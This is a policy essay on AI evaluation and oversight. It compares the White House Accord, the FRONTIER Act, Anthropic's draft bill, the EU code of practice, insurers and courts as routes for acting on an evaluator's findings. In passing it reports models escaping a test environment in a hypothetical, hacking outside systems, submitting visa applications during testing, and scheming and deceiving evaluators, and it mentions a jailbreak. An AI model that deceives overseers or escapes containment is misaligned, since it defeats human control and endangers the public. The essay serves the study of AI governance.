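None of these ways of paying evaluators would guarantee them access. Even if a fund gave METR a ten-year grant, Anthropic could end METR's access the next day. Companies could reduce that risk without government involvement by signing fixed-term access agreements, with an outside arbitrator to decide whether a company had good reason to end one early. Only a law could make a company admit evaluators if it refused to sign.

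## Who must act on an evaluator's findings

Even an evaluator with secure funding and a long access agreement can find a danger that the company then ignores. Suppose she works inside a large AI company and discovers that a new model, which staff already use for research, can escape its test environment and attack a power grid by itself. The safety team thinks she is exaggerating, and the company plans to release the model in three weeks. The outcome depends on whom she must tell, who may stop the model, and what anyone can do if the company refuses to act.

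In the United States, the company would mostly decide for itself whether to act on an evaluator's findings. Outside evaluators have no power to delay a release, and neither do the officials who review models under the June 2026 executive order, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes. Companies sometimes ignore warnings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

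### A finding under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using a term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

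1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

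The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to a schedule with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene the board committee. But the schedule sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company that signed a contract on 31 December would comply even if the work began in June. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports no penalty for missing the 31 December deadline.

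In the power-grid case, the evaluator would report to the board committee. A committee that believed her could press for a delay, and a board can usually replace a chief executive who won't listen. But if the committee sided with management, none of the four layers would require anyone to tell the government or the public. Even a board that wants to act may not be able to. OpenAI's board had to take Sam Altman back within days of firing him.

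Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, Mascellino reports, told journalists that AI firms should police themselves. Basu writes that the accord's text acknowledges that laws may eventually make sense, and that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

The task force has since asked for more than the accord does. According to a State Department spokesman, its first "action" came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). In October the task force told companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Incident reports are useful, but a dangerous ability that has not yet caused trouble may not count as an incident.

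### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The FRONTIER Act, the main bill before Congress, would give an evaluator's finding legal consequences. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with four other members. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, still pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

The strictest rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) apply to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would work on better terms than METR has ever had. It could see unredacted records, question staff and examine models that the company uses only internally. It would report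 at least every six months, sending each report to Commerce and the company at the same time.

If a licensed verifier found the power-grid danger, the bill would work like this:

1. The verifier has at most 72 hours after concluding that the risk is imminent and catastrophic to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.
2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there isn't time.
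3. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable.
5. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but must obey it in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

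Violating an order could cost the company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The bill calls such a risk *imminent* if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this could cover a risk that exists today even if the harm is years away, though a developer's lawyers would surely argue that Congress meant something narrower.

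The weakest point is step 2, because the Secretary may act but doesn't have to. The bill sets no deadline for answering a verifier's referral. It requires the Secretary to tell Congress about orders, but not about referrals the Secretary ignores. State attorneys general could opt in to receive referrals, so someone outside Washington might know about the danger, but the attorneys general couldn't issue an emergency order.

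### Findings short of an emergency

Most findings will be less serious than an imminent attack on a power grid. A verifier might find, for example, that a company's monitoring misses too much. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send Commerce the verifier's opinion and a summary of the findings, and publish a redacted version. Federal or state officials who think the company has redacted too much can ask Commerce to review the redactions.

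But the bill doesn't directly require the company to carry out the verifier's recommendations. Commerce would write the rules on when corrective action is mandatory. If those rules were weak, a company could answer every report on time, ignore the verifier's advice and still comply. Companies would have to follow their own published safety frameworks, though, for which Commerce would set minimum requirements.

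A company that broke the reporting rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. That is more than a fifth of annual revenue for a developer that barely qualifies as very large, but less than 1% for one that makes $50 billion.

Verifiers may also lack the expertise to make the judgment the bill requires. The bill treats a company's precautions as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe has an expected harm of $5 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $20 billion. An evaluator who is good at detecting dangerous behaviour may have no idea how to estimate those benefits. The company will have the best figures, but also a strong interest in overstating them.

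Verifiers would also not assess the government's use of AI, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Buterin predicted an exemption much like this one.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has been showing lawmakers a different bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that Politico did not say whether anyone planned to introduce it. The draft uses the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion, but differs in who can stop a model. Evaluators would register with Commerce and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency or official could do so.

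The two 72-hour deadlines start at different times. The FRONTIER Act's begins when the verifier concludes that the danger exists, while the one in Anthropic's draft, as Politico described it, begins when the evaluator completes the assessment. Under the draft, an evaluator who found the danger in week two of a ten-week assessment could wait another eight weeks before the 72 hours began, and by then the company in the power-grid case would have released its model.

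Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, makes three main criticisms:

- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".
- The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model.
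- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthropic had seemed to want something stronger in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for evaluators who publish reviews of a developer's tests, standards for those evaluators, and "regulatory authority with teeth". The Next Web's headline at the time was *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. According to Quartz (2026), the company also wanted state rules to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal.

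The export controls on Anthropic's models came shortly after the company published that policy, as noted in an analysis from Fudan University. Bot Mutiny, again relaying Politico, writes that officials made the decision in a "whirlwind series of phone calls". Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this explains the draft, and that Anthropic now fears rules against itself more than it worries about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. That experience gives Anthropic good reason to want a judge involved, but it doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

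After the criticism, Anthropic admitted that the part of the draft that overrides state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Stanciuc (2026) reported this in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* four days after the leak.

### Private regulators with a public licence

Both bills have private evaluators do the testing under some form of public authority. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a fuller version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, a government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy regulation from one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any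 that fails to achieve the outcomes.

This could suit people who want many testers but accept that somebody needs authority. Companies would have to undergo the tests, but officials wouldn't have to design them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing into law technical standards that would soon be out of date. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, likes the prospect of a competitive market.

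Competition can also reward leniency. Suppose a verifier can win a $20 million contract by being lenient with a company, but would lose a licence worth $60 million if the government noticed. Leniency is profitable on average unless the government catches it more than a third of the time. Pollution auditors in Gujarat sold false reports even though the regulator could strike them off for dishonesty.

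Lax verifiers would be especially hard to catch when the risks are catastrophic, because catastrophes are so rare. Suppose each company under a lax verifier has a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, and each company under a strict one has a 0.1% chance. If each verifier has three clients for five years, the lax one still has an 86% chance of a record with no catastrophes, compared with 98.5% for the strict one. The government would probably learn nothing from these records, so it would have to check the verifiers' work directly. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce do this by ordering a fresh assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings.

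States have considered less strict versions. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, originally proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That defence would have given companies less reason to be careful once they were certified. The bill didn't pass that year.

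The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for the largest developers and protects the verifiers rather than the developers. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. That would let small groups take on dangerous work without fear of bankruptcy, but a careless verifier would risk little except its licence.

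The Illinois legislature went further than California by passing SB 315, which requires independent third-party audits. The June draft of the federal bill built on that requirement, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but the final bill would stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers. Its sponsors want to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). One national standard is easier to follow, but if the Commerce Department licensed bad verifiers, no state could require better ones.

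### The European route

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines private evaluation with public authority differently. Developers that sign it promise to have independent outside evaluators test models with systemic risk, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after searching early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it could also exempt a developer that found none because its terms were unattractive.

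The developer passes the evaluator's findings to the EU's AI Office by including available outside reports in the model report it must send. The developer also promises not to go ahead if it judges the risk unacceptable, but it sets the criteria itself. If the AI Office disagreed, the Commission could use its powers under the AI Act to restrict or recall the model. Those powers also cover developers that haven't signed the code, such as Meta.

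| Arrangement | Whom a finding of serious danger must reach | Who may stop the model | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | A committee of the company's board | The company | No penalty |
| EU code and AI Act | The AI Office, through the developer's report | The company, then the Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce, within 72 hours of completing the assessment | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The company would be defying a court |
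| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours of the conclusion | The Secretary, with court review later | Up to $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations |

The evaluator in the power-grid case could count on a quick decision only if officials wanted to make one. In Europe, she would also need the developer to pass on her report promptly.

### Buyers, insurers and courts

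People who reject state control over releases hope that other pressures will make companies act. Publicity is the easiest to apply. It got Anthropic to promise changes to its draft bill within days, and a run of embarrassing incidents led to the White House Accord. But an evaluator may not have much to publish if the company can redact the evidence, or if the danger concerns an internal model that outsiders have never heard of.

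Buyers can set more specific conditions. A bank or hospital could refuse to sign a contract unless the developer agreed to outside testing and to report serious findings within, say, three days. Governments could do the same, and both federal bills would probably have to leave them that option to be politically workable. The FRONTIER Act expressly preserves states' authority over the AI systems their own governments buy. But buyers mainly protect themselves. A hospital cares whether a model leaks patients' records, but has less reason to pay more for testing whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. Purchase conditions also don't cover models that a company keeps for its own research, because nobody buys them.

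Insurers pay for the accidents they cover, and some already reward outside testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, sells insurance for AI agents together with a safety standard and audits. An insurer could raise its price when an evaluator finds a flaw. If a finding raised the insurer's estimate of the annual chance of a $500 million claim from 0.1% to 1%, its expected annual cost would rise from $500,000 to $5 million.

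A small company might fix its product to avoid paying an extra $4.5 million a year, but a leading AI developer would hardly notice the expense. Insurers also care less about harm beyond the policy limit, because a $100 billion catastrophe would cost this insurer no more than a $500 million one. They may also refuse to cover AI at all. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies.

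Courts could give an evaluator's report more force, because it affects what a company should have known. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and an accident would cost $5 billion. If the company reasonably believed that the chance of an accident was 0.1%, the expected loss would be $5 million and it could justify doing nothing. If an evaluator then showed that the chance was 1%, the expected loss would be $50 million, and the company would be negligent if it did nothing.

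This gives companies a reason to take findings seriously, but also a reason not to commission evaluations, since a critical report could become evidence in a lawsuit. A law that requires evaluation removes that choice. The FRONTIER Act would also require companies and verifiers to keep unredacted reports for at least five years. It exempts reports held by Commerce from public records requests, but doesn't similarly protect them from a plaintiff's lawyers.

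Some Democrats want to strengthen this pressure. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Easier lawsuits would help most with harms common enough to produce many claims. They would help less with a catastrophe, because courts act only after the harm, when the company may be unable to pay for it.

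### When companies have acted on outside findings

Companies have changed models and safeguards because of outside findings, usually when the change was easy to make. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, together, could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also reported patches after METR and Redwood Research tested its internal monitoring.

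Problems with a model's behaviour are harder to fix. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against using it even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic kept training the model and released a later version, in which it said the problem was largely gone. This is good evidence that an evaluator with no authority can influence a company. But Apollo's advice concerned an unfinished version that Anthropic would have kept training anyway, and Anthropic itself judged whether the later one was good enough. It is hard to find a public case in which a company gave up a profitable release because an outside evaluator objected.

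Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak in Fable 5 led to two leading models being taken offline in June, but only because the government imposed export controls. The episode shows how much faster a company acts when the state can compel it, but also how badly the state can choose when to do so, since the jailbreak probably posed little danger.

### Should the state be able to block a model?

Opponents of a blocking power have several good arguments. The president can fire a Secretary of Commerce at will, and this administration is already fighting one leading developer in court. An official could halt a company's model just before a rival's launch. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry complaint about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". Howard's objections to licensing would apply equally to giving one official control over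 every leading model.

The FRONTIER Act leaves room for abuse. Courts can't review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except to hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. A Secretary could therefore halt a model for up to 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to justify it to a judge. The bill forbids a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different, but even one 45-day halt is long for this industry.

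Supporters can reply that the government has already shown it will stop models without a proper process. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, an essay about the clash between Anthropic and the government, describes a hypothetical country with a large drug industry and no drug regulator, where a company announces a cancer cure that kills at a slightly higher dose. Officials there would probably use whatever powers they had to respond, as American officials did with export controls. Each bill would make its own process the only federal way to halt a model over imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would also require the government to describe the danger and what would end the order, which officials did not have to do in June. But officials could still give a different reason for acting, such as the security of military supplies.

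Giving no one outside the company the power to block a model also has a drawback, because even an honest, well-run company could reject a warning that the public would want it to heed. Halting a model makes sense when the expected harm it prevents is greater than the cost of the halt. If a 45-day halt costs $3 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $300 billion, it is worthwhile when the catastrophe is more than 1% likely. A company would count all of its lost revenue but only the part of the catastrophe it expected to pay for. If that part were a tenth, the company would halt only when the risk was above 10%.

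The better parts of the two bills could be combined. The government should be able to stop a model at once when a qualified evaluator reports an imminent danger, because waiting for a court could take too long. A judge who owes the government no deference should then review the order within a week or two, weighing the harm of blocking the model against the harm of leaving it running. This review would make it hard for an official to use a weak warning as a pretext.

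A referral still wouldn't help if the Secretary ignored it. Congress could require the Secretary to answer every referral in writing within a few days, and let the evaluator ask the court for an order herself if no answer came. This could lead to frivolous petitions, though an evaluator who could lose her licence would probably be careful about filing one.
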